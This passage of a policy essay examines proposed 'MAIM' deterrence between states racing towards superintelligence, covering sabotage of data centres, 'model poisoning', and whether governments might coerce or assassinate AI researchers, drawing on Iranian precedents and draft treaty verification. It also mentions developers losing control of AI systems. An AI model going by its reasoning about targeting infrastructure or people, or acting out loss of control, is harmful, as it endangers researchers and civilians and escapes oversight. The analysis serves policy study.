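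- Governments should tell one another which AI activities would lead them to attack, and how they would escalate. They should tie these threats to concrete security interests and keep discussing the thresholds as the technology changes.
- Each side should maintain its ability to spy on and sabotage the other's projects, so that the threat remains real.
- Companies should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.
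- States should learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, so that they do not attack a data centre that runs consumer software.
- Developers should avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.
- In time, states should verify where advanced chips are and inspect data centres, possibly with the help of AI.

Some of these measures would make attacks easier. A government would have to accept that its rival can see into and damage its most advanced projects, and would have to persuade private companies to accept this too.

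### What the proposals say about people

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not include killing researchers on their escalation ladder, but they expect some of the insiders who tamper with a project to act under blackmail. Although such an operation targets the model, it would still coerce the employee.

Under the proposal, states would also watch researchers. Jason Ross Arnold's critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), quotes "the professional activities of AI developers' scientists" from the proposal's list of things to observe. Arnold would extend the list to talent more broadly, because new ideas may matter as much as chips. Governments collect this kind of information for many purposes, and studying a researcher's work is very different from threatening her. But to monitor researchers, an intelligence service would need to know who the important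 ones were and what each of them did, which Israel knew about Iran's weapons scientists before it killed them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar future. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries keep AI at a low level by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. The disruption could escalate from cyberattacks, through "model poisoning", to the destruction of data centres or of the supply chains for AI chips. The scenario does not include staff or researchers as targets. Barnett and Scher also ask how a state could show that its strikes would hit only data centres and spare population centres.

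The precedents they cite are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. They omit the five Iranian scientists who had been assassinated by 2020 and the American plan to kidnap or kill Werner Heisenberg. In two of their three examples, then, a state that sabotaged equipment also targeted scientists or was prepared to.

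Hendrycks and Khoja also use Iran as a precedent, comparing MAIM in a September 2025 essay to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Three months earlier, Israeli strikes that killed nine scientists had begun the war in which the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. The essay does not mention the scientists. Nothing in it suggests that Hendrycks and Khoja favour killing researchers, and building data centres in remote places would reduce the number of deaths from attacks. But they do not say that researchers should be off limits.

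One writer on the subject does include killing. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate published in December 2025, lists six kinds of attack that China might make to slow American AI, in rising order of severity:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. sabotage of data centres that nobody can trace, for example by secretly hired criminals who cut cables;
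3. "Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers";
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

Delaney drew the list partly from *Superintelligence Strategy* but added the assassinations. In Delaney's view, the attacks become much less likely further down the list, so killing researchers would be much less likely than hacking but more likely than missile strikes. Delaney does not explain the ranking. The reason may be that a state can avoid acknowledging its part in a series of murders, as Israel did before 2025, but can hardly do so with a missile attack.

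### Whether states could see each other's progress

A state can only deter what it can detect. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, thinks that chips, computing power and data centres, which governments can most easily observe, are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm could matter more than another data centre. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less computing power than comparable American models. He also expects progress to come in bursts, and in many laboratories at once. Spying can add to the danger, since a government that finds a foreign agent inside an AI company cannot easily tell whether he came to monitor the work or to steal it.

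Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If China bought large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might conclude that a superintelligence project was under way and sabotage the service needlessly. It might also miss a real breakthrough and respond too late. Each side would know that the other might strike early out of fear, which would give both a reason to strike first.

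Iran's nuclear programme presented a similar problem. Satellites can find data centres, as they can find enrichment plants, but they can't find the ideas that make a model better, which are more like a physicist's calculations.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) partly support them in *Against racing to AGI*, which lists preventive war among the dangers of racing because a state that expects a rival to gain total dominance has an incentive to attack first. But blaming the race does not fully answer Arnold's objection, because a government that has already prepared sabotage and announced when it would use it can act on a false alarm faster than one that has not.

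The threshold for an attack is also in dispute. Hendrycks has suggested attacking when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, considers this too late, since such research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A country could also approach the threshold in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but he notes that states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, and without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

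Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that threats can work without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The example is reasonable up to a point, but a change in how a company does its research is much harder to see than a power grid failure.

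### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney identified seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and asked whether each applies to AI. Some of their points build on a paper by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation. The table compares Wildeford and Delaney's doubts with the answers that Hendrycks and Khoja give or imply.

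| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A clear event to respond to | AI progresses gradually, with no equivalent of a missile launch | Automated AI research is a usable threshold, and vague thresholds can also deter |
| Warning of an attack | States may hide projects or misjudge them | Every AI race has this problem, and inspections would reduce it |
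| Knowledge of who attacked | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who is behind it |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Uncertain | Unnecessary, because the sabotage is pre-emptive |
| Retaliation that almost always succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and companies can rebuild or move | Data centres are vulnerable and hard to hide |
| Weapons that do not launch themselves | Developers may lose control of AI | Loss of control gives other states another reason to intervene |
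| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Security agencies are likely to understand the stakes |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is when the damage happens. Under MAD, a state promises to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons must survive the attack and it must be able to identify the attacker. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project before the project can threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this removes two of the seven objections, the ones about surviving a first strike and tracing an attack.

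However, pre-emption also makes MAIM less like the Cold War, the reassuring comparison. When nuclear deterrence works, nobody fires, whereas pre-emption requires action whenever a rival crosses the threshold, perhaps repeatedly. In Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja offer as the closer parallel, Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 led to another war eight months later. They might answer that Iran could not threaten the United States with comparable damage, whereas China and the United States could each cripple the other's AI projects. But that would also make an attack on either far more dangerous than one on Iran.

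### Whether the threat would stop a state

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to present the case for racing, which they reject. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Only the order of these scores is meaningful, but the game can illustrate what a threat of sabotage must achieve. The last two rows of the table reduce the score of any state that races by an invented amount to represent sabotage.

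| One state's choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no sabotage | 4 | 2 |
| Race, sabotage costs 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Race, sabotage costs 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If sabotage lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5, a state does better to hold back when its rival holds back (3 against 2.5), but better to race when its rival races (0.5 against 0). Holding back is the better choice whatever its rival does only if sabotage lowers the payoff by more than 2. A threat of sabotage could therefore be strong enough to keep states from starting a race but too weak to end one that has begun.

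The RAND researchers make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, and a state that defies it may lose its programme to sabotage, so the state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. In the game, if sabotage only wiped out what a state gains by racing against a racing rival, it would lower the state's payoff by exactly 2, making the two choices equal.

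Abecassis doubts that sabotage would achieve even that much. Developers constantly monitor a model during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Computing equipment is harder to attack all at once, because different organisations run different machines and can switch them off when something goes wrong. In the policy exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. He admits this is a small sample, and players in a game can underrate what real attacks would do.

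If sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to include harm to other things the state values. Deterrence theorists call this punishment, as opposed to denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail. Punishment usually carries a greater risk of escalation. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, even though the proposal mainly describes attacks on AI projects.

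Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The threat could steer developers away from the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion. Protecting a project would take money and time away from research. And a state that ignored demands for inspections and endured the early attacks would reveal its intentions, after which others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". They believe no state would race at all costs if it expected this response. The deterrent therefore depends largely on the next steps, which they leave vague and which sound more like punishment than denial.

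It is also unclear whether a state would carry out its threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney note that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD only after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities.

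They also reject the RAND researchers' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. International lawyers would be hard to persuade, since few accept the use of force against a weapon that a rival has not yet built.

Delaney estimates how likely this is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney says the separate figures are personal judgements, and a reader who commented on the review put the combined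 figure at about 60% for milder forms of sabotage. Both Delaney and the reader thought cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes.

### Hardened data centres

Better security would protect AI companies from thieves and saboteurs, but it could also make an attack more violent. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. With weaker security, rivals could still see what the companies were doing and disrupt it by hacking, and would be less likely to resort to missiles. If a company were almost impossible to hack, a rival determined to stop it might have only military options left.

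Weaker security also lets in other intruders. Barnett and Scher say that a stable system of sabotage threats would need security good enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for rival governments to get in. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level, or why it would want to. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly. Each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair, so the attacker could run out of methods short of war.

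Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States could harden its data centres, conceal its progress and commit to massive retaliation against any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on thresholds. It would also preserve the chance of winning the race, which some American politicians may be unwilling to give up.

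Hardening might also lead a rival to give up on sabotage. The reader who commented on Delaney's review thought that China, faced with strong defences, would probably speed up its own programme rather than strike. The same reader pointed out that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. A state could hide a project of that size much more easily than a large data centre.

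Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can observe these before anyone trains a dangerous model. This would delay some of AI's benefits, and it would work only while advanced AI still needed large numbers of specialized chips. If small hidden sites were enough, a state that wanted to stop the work would have few buildings to attack and might target researchers instead.

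## Whether such deterrence would reach AI researchers

The sabotage proposal already involves some coercion of people, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect some insiders to tamper with a project under blackmail. A government that adopted it might go further and threaten, kidnap or kill researchers who kept working. Among the writers on the proposal, only Delaney lists assassination as a possible step. But a frightened government may do things no strategist recommended, so its incentives are a better guide to its actions than the proposal's wording.

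### Why a government might turn to people

If sabotaging equipment stopped working, a government that still feared a project would look for another way to slow it. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and disrupt the main AI projects now, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A foreign intelligence service might not find a project spread over a few small sites, but it would find the staff more easily, since many of them have published papers and spoken at conferences under their own names, as Iran's scientists did.

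Losing people could also deprive a project of knowledge that money can't quickly replace. Training a large model involves many small choices about data, chips and settings, and published papers explain only some of them. An engineer who has watched several large training runs fail may notice trouble long before a newcomer would. MacKenzie and Spinardi found this kind of tacit knowledge among American bomb designers. Secrecy can leave only a few people with a full understanding of the work, as it probably did in Iran, and an AI company that divided a sensitive project among small teams could end up in the same position.

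The attacker might also expect to avoid blame, as Israel largely did for the killings in Tehran before 2025. A government that feared war could therefore see murder as less risky than bombing a building.

Israel justified killing Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 by pointing to the knowledge they had built up over decades, and another government could apply the same reasoning to any science it feared. Earlier assassins had begun killing Iranian scientists at about the time Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, so the attacks on people did not wait for sabotage of the machines to fail.

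Fear of a rival's dominance could give a government a strong enough motive to target AI researchers. A government frightened enough to consider the preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of would probably not rule out killing a project's staff on principle. The researchers' safety would then depend on whether killing them would work and what consequences the attacker would face.

### What would survive a researcher's death

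A trained model is a set of files. If all its developers died, anyone with the files and enough chips could still run it, and other engineers could train it further. The company's code, records of experiments and internal messages would also survive. Iran's bomb designers left documents too, but people would still have to build a weapon from them. Killing AI researchers could therefore slow work on a company's next model without reducing what its current model can do.

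A country with several leading companies is also harder to delay than a single state programme. Suppose three companies in one country would reach a dangerous capability in January, March and May if nobody interfered. An attack that delayed the first company by six months, to July, would delay the country by only two months, because the second company would still succeed in March. To delay the country until July, the attacker would also have to set back the second company by four months and the third by two. Iran had no such competition, since SPND was the main home of its weapons expertise.

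The example assumes that the companies are similarly advanced and that each could succeed alone. If one company had found an important method that the others lacked, an attacker who knew this might need to harm only a small group. But researchers change jobs, and companies work out one another's methods, so such an advantage might not last long. The attacker would also need very good information about who understood the method, and Tobey doubted that governments could obtain such information even for nuclear projects.

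### Why buildings are easier to attack

During the 2026 war, Iran attacked the buildings of American technology companies. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March, disrupting banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. On 3 April an officer of the Revolutionary Guards published a video with satellite images of a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants.

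These cases support the view that a saboteur would target buildings rather than researchers. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, described commercial data centres as "large, relatively fragile" and without air defences of their own. They cannot move, and their owners often announce where they are. To kill a particular engineer, a government first needs agents who can find out where he is and what he does.

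But Iran may have chosen data centres partly because it could reach them. They were within range of its drones, while most of the companies' senior researchers were on another continent. The buildings it hit also provided ordinary commercial services, so the strikes are weak evidence of how a state would try to stop the training of an advanced model.

### Nationality, employers and retaliation

Leading AI companies, especially American ones, recruit from many countries. A foreign government that killed a researcher could anger both her home country and the country where she worked. She might even be one of its own citizens. Most researchers also work for private companies, and an engineer who trains commercial models has a strong legal claim to protection. A government would find it harder to present her death as a blow against an enemy's military than Israel did with scientists employed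 by Iran's defence ministry.

Intimidation could be more effective against AI researchers because they can leave their jobs more easily. An Iranian physicist had no obvious employer abroad, and his government could stop him from leaving. An AI researcher, like the German engineers in Egypt, can usually resign, move to another company or go home, and a skilled one would have plenty of offers. A government that wanted to shrink a rival's AI workforce might achieve more with warnings and generous salaries than with murder, and would run less risk of war.

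The risk of retaliation is the strongest reason to expect restraint between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, large intelligence services and AI researchers of their own to lose. Iran, by contrast, tried to avenge its scientists in 2012, but most of the attacks attributed to it failed.

A secret killing would weaken this deterrent, since a government may hesitate to punish a rival it only suspects. But an attacker would struggle to remain unidentified while killing enough people to damage an entire AI industry. One researcher's death might pass for an accident or a robbery. If several senior people at competing companies died within a few months, their government would suspect a foreign state even without proof. Israel could deny the isolated killings of 2010 to 2020, but not the far more damaging strikes of 2025.

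The table compares Iran's weapons work with frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable models of the day.

| Feature | Iran's weapons work | Frontier AI | Effect on the danger to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of key people | Unknown; Israel's military named 11 in June 2025 | Unknown; several companies do similar work in parallel | Lower for AI, unless one company has a method the others lack |
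| Secrecy | Hidden project, with staff in open university posts | Company secrets, but many researchers are publicly known | Mixed, because people are easy to identify but their importance is hard to judge |
| Nationality | Iranian | Many nationalities, especially in American companies | Killing costs more; threats and job offers may work better |
| Employer | Defence ministry and universities | Mostly private companies | Killing is harder to justify; staff can resign |
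| Power to retaliate | Missiles and agents, but no nuclear weapons | The United States and China have nuclear weapons | Much lower between those two countries |
| What survives a death | Documents and former students | Trained models, code, records and colleagues | Lower for AI |

The comparison suggests that the United States and China are unlikely to wage a campaign of murder against each other's researchers in peacetime. Recruitment, blackmail and threats are more likely because they take fewer resources and do not require a government to risk war. Researchers would have less protection in a country that could not retaliate, or in one already at war, where the fear of starting a war no longer restrains the attacker.

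### How AI that does research changes a person's importance

AI companies now use their own models for a growing part of their research. Anthropic, an American AI company, said in September 2026 that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own progress, based on ratings made by its own models.

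OpenAI, a competitor, said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, but both said people were still directing the work.

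As AI systems take over research tasks, individual researchers could become either more or less important. Suppose that 100 researchers contribute equally to a project, so one death removes 1% of the work. If AI systems then take over most of the tasks and ten people each direct a tenth of the project, the death of one of them interrupts 10% of the work until someone else takes over. That may take days if the other 90 are still employed and understand the project. If the company has let them go, or they have lost touch with the details, each of the ten is far harder to replace than any of the original 100 was.

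If AI later became able to choose research directions and check results as well, a researcher's death would interrupt almost nothing. Individual researchers might therefore become more important for a time, then less. Anthropic's index measures how much work AI leads, not how many people could replace the supervisors, so its rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show whether this is happening.

Hendrycks would have states attack once AI research was fully automated, but by then killing the company's staff would not stop the research, and the attacker would have to disrupt the computers. Killing people would make more sense earlier, while the project still depended on them, but the evidence of danger would then be weaker. Researchers have most reason to worry about a government that expects its rival to automate research soon. It might want to act in that earlier period, and might persuade itself that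 a few deaths were better than a later attack on data centres.

A government that wants to stop an AI project because it fears the developers will lose control of the system has a reason not to target the researchers. Some of them test the system for dangerous behaviour and would know how to correct it or shut it down, so killing them or frightening them into leaving could cause the accident the government wants to prevent. This would matter less to a government that feared only its rival's success.

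### AI specialists and buildings hit in 2025 and 2026

The two wars with Iran are a limited test, because Israel was openly killing scientists and could presumably have chosen AI specialists too. Majid Tajan Jari, an AI researcher and teacher, died from injuries suffered in Tehran on 13 June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security cites an Iranian report that a building opposite his home exploded. Airwars archived an unnamed commenter's post on an online tribute to him, which said that the blast wrecked his building and that he died after several operations. The two accounts agree, though the commenter may have been repeating the news. The Institute could not establish whether he was a target or had any link to the weapons programme. The simplest explanation is that the attackers were aiming at the building opposite.

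A second name is even less certain. An Iranian government letter protesting the deaths listed Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, aged 33, as a leading AI specialist. Other reports named a scientist, Mahdi Zakerian Amiri. The Institute searched for Zakerian, found only an expert in international relations, and could not resolve the conflict between the accounts.

In 2026 an air strike hit a building where people were working on AI. The president of Sharif University of Technology (2026), Iran's best-known engineering school, wrote to other universities that American and Israeli forces had struck its Information and Communication Technology Center in the early hours of 6 April. He said the attack destroyed servers and decades of research data, but his letter did not mention AI. An Associated Press report in Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), also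 describes the site as an information technology facility. A professor told the agency that all the university's web services were down.

Other accounts focused on AI. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relayed a claim by the Iranian agency Fars that the data centre supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. According to Hearst's *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (2026), the university's president said that staff at its AI centre had spent two years training models in Persian. A student who worked there told Hearst that the strike had destroyed most of the equipment and that the centre had no military connection.

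Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) provides the best independent evidence. It compares satellite images from 6 March and 12 June, which show clear damage to one campus building but not why it was bombed. The president told Al Jazeera that he believed the enemy did not want Iran to master AI, but he offered no evidence of the attackers' reasoning.

Israel could have had other reasons. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that the United States, the EU and Britain had sanctioned Sharif over alleged cooperation with military and nuclear bodies. Israel said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* reports that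 the military listed wind tunnels, a chemistry centre and an engineering centre among its targets at another campus, the Revolutionary Guards' Imam Hossein University.

The public evidence about Sharif is thinner. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentioned reports that AI systems linked to defence research might have been the target, but it did not identify them, and it noted that Israel had released no detailed evidence about facilities on the campus. Many other universities were also hit. Iran's science ministry counted at least 30 that came under fire, while the British Society for Middle Eastern Studies counted at least 16 damaged universities and research centres. The attacks also hit a laser laboratory and a vaccine institute, so they do not suggest a particular concern with AI.

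Ramezani (2026) offers a more likely explanation in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*. Dual-use research has both civilian and military applications, as does much work on AI. An attacker might destroy a university's computers because they could help guide missiles, without fearing that the university was about to build superintelligence. Persian-language models trained under sanctions were not an attempt at world dominance.

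Nobody died at Sharif, which was teaching online because of the war. In June the president put the university's wartime losses at about $53 million. By late November it had opened a centre for the use of AI in the energy industry, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster with a reason to advertise Iran's recovery, and a new centre does not mean that the university has replaced its lost data. But its people had survived and could start again. Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice president, said after the strike that the country's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". He meant it as defiance, but a government determined to stop the research could conclude that it should attack people.

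Iranian media have also presented a death in France as an assassination. Ali Ehsanian, an electrical engineer who worked on AI and wireless networks, died in Nice in the spring of 2026. Ben Ari (2026), in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*, reports that Press TV blamed Mossad while acknowledging that the cause of death was still under investigation. The broadcaster described his cooperation with Iran's defence ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020 and earlier Israeli killings of scientists, but neither is evidence of how he died.

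Press TV gave the date of death as 28 March, but a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry placed it in April. The spokesman linked the death to the murders of two other Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism, which is a different explanation from Press TV's. Press TV itself reported that French police had not confirmed a murder inquiry and that prosecutors had announced no charges. Unless French investigators publish more, his death should not count as a targeted killing of an AI researcher.

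An air strike killed Saeed Shamghadri and his family on 22 March 2026, but his death does not strengthen the case either, because the reports do not identify him as an AI specialist. Hearst, citing Iran's state news agency, describes him as an electrical engineer at Isfahan University of Technology, while other reports place him at Iran University of Science and Technology.

### Threats to AI company staff

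The clearest case of a state threatening AI company employees came from Iran. On 31 March 2026 the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, most of them American technology firms, as targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* quotes the Guards' claim that American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East* reports that the Guards told employees to leave their workplaces "to save their lives". The Guards also told residents within a kilometre to evacuate. Quartz quotes their warning that from then on, "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed".

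Iran was therefore threatening AI company staff in response to killings of its own officials and citizens. It objected to the military use of the companies' products, not to their research, and its list also included a bank, a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer. The order to evacuate suggests that the Guards meant to attack buildings rather than hunt individual engineers. Even so, an employee in the region would have had good reason to stay at home. A threat to a workplace can drive researchers away without naming any of them, and a government could issue one long before it was prepared to commit murder.

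Private individuals may also attack AI company staff out of anger or fear about AI, but they would not be carrying out a government's policy, and no government could call them off in return for a concession. Such attacks can frighten people into leaving a company, but they are not evidence that states have begun to coerce researchers. Private and state attacks may be hard to tell apart at first, especially if a government secretly hires criminals, as Delaney imagines for attacks on data centres. Iranian accounts of Ehsanian's death already mix suspicions of Mossad with fears of racist violence. Between nuclear-armed rivals, similar confusion could lead one government to retaliate for a crime the other did not commit.

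## What it would mean for an agreement to limit AI

States that fear one another's AI projects could agree to limit them instead of threatening sabotage. Each government would want proof that the others were keeping to the limits. Under a strict agreement, some of that proof would have to come from the people who build AI systems. Inspectors might ask who those people are, what they have worked on and what they are doing now. Israel had much the same information about Iran's weapons scientists before it killed them.

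### Why limits on chips are not enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed proposals, a draft treaty with commentary by MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, which might take decades. The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

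Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits. The computation needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year, so a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers could then train it without approval. A single invention can bring a larger drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training methods that avoid monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

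Inspectors could not enforce the research limits by watching chips alone. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations behind two leading models had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is half the number the draft would let an owner keep without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. For this kind of research, inspectors might have to watch the researchers instead.

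### What the proposals ask of researchers

Under the MIRI draft, each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers whose work comes close to the limits and punish those who exceed those limits. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, and the researcher's home state could supervise. Officials might also track where these people work and place auditors inside some organisations. Members would have to protect employees who report violations, and offer them and their families asylum.

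Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are critical to advanced AI development. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on published contributor lists from six companies, which range from 168 to 1,135 names. They think that probably only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models. A broader definition would include many more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

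Scher's 2026 paper describes 28 ways to verify compliance. The organisations and individuals most able to break the rules would declare themselves to inspectors. They might then have to accept monitoring software on their work devices, or work in secure offices without personal phones. Undercover agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project, and governments could use lie detectors, though Scher notes that scientists have not established their reliability. Much milder measures include having five or more employees from different parts of a company sign a statement that it is doing no banned research. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would work best for finding secret projects, and software that reviews code would work best for declared organisations.

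A looser agreement that capped only the computation used for training would need no register of researchers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how states might relax or leave such an agreement, and accepts that AI would keep improving under it because developers would still find better data and methods. States could therefore leave researchers alone if they only wanted to slow AI, but probably not if they wanted to stop it.

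### The same names in other hands

An AI agreement that relied on interviews would have the same problem Tobey saw in nuclear inspections. The information inspectors use to tell whether a country is cheating could also help an enemy identify people to threaten, bribe or kill.

A plain list of staff would add little to the danger, since many AI researchers already publish under their own names. Interview records would be much more sensitive, because they could show who solved which problem and who could restart a banned project. The archive Israel took from Tehran in 2018 contained this kind of information about the Amad Plan.

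Under the MIRI draft, an international technical body would collect the declarations and inspection results and would have to pass them all, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two governments with the strongest motive to cripple each other's AI industry would then each hold detailed records about the other's researchers. Other articles of the draft tell officials to keep personal information as confidential as possible, and make it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorisation. It is hard to see how officials could follow all of these rules.

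The United States and China could each retaliate if the other misused the records, which would give their researchers some protection. Researchers in smaller countries would have less. Their records would also go to Washington and Beijing, but the draft gives no other member the same right to see everything, and their own governments might be too weak to respond to an attack.

An enemy would have less reason to attack researchers who had stopped their work. But Israel killed Iranian scientists for what they knew, more than 20 years after the Amad Plan ended, and former AI researchers would also keep their knowledge. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That could lead to a trial, which is far better than an assassination. But a government that had already decided to kill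 a researcher could use the label to justify the killing.

Nobody has shown that information given to the IAEA led to a killing, so the danger from inspection records is still mostly hypothetical. But a government deciding whether to hand over researchers' names would consider future risks, and might not trust every state that could see them.

### Whether compliance made Iran safer

A government will accept limits more readily if it believes that compliance will protect it. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls the promise of that protection coercive assurance. He explains it with an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, quoted by Harvard's Belfer Center: someone who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot a person who stops. Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that even a severe and believable threat can fail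 if the target does not believe this promise.

Iran's experience is a test of whether such promises hold. The table lists the attacks on its scientists alongside the state of diplomacy at the time.

| Date | What happened to the scientists | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to November 2020 | No assassinations; Israel reportedly ended its campaign in 2013 | Negotiating, then within the enrichment limits of the 2015 agreement until July 2019 |
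| 27 November 2020 | Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh | Over the limits, but still giving inspectors wide access; Joe Biden, who wanted to rejoin the agreement, had just won the US election |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel killed nine | Enriching uranium to 60% and in breach of its IAEA obligations; another round of talks with the United States due in Oman two days later |
| 28 February 2026 | Israel killed the chairman of SPND and a former chairman | Refusing to let inspectors check its enriched uranium; talks with the United States held in Geneva two days earlier and due to continue |

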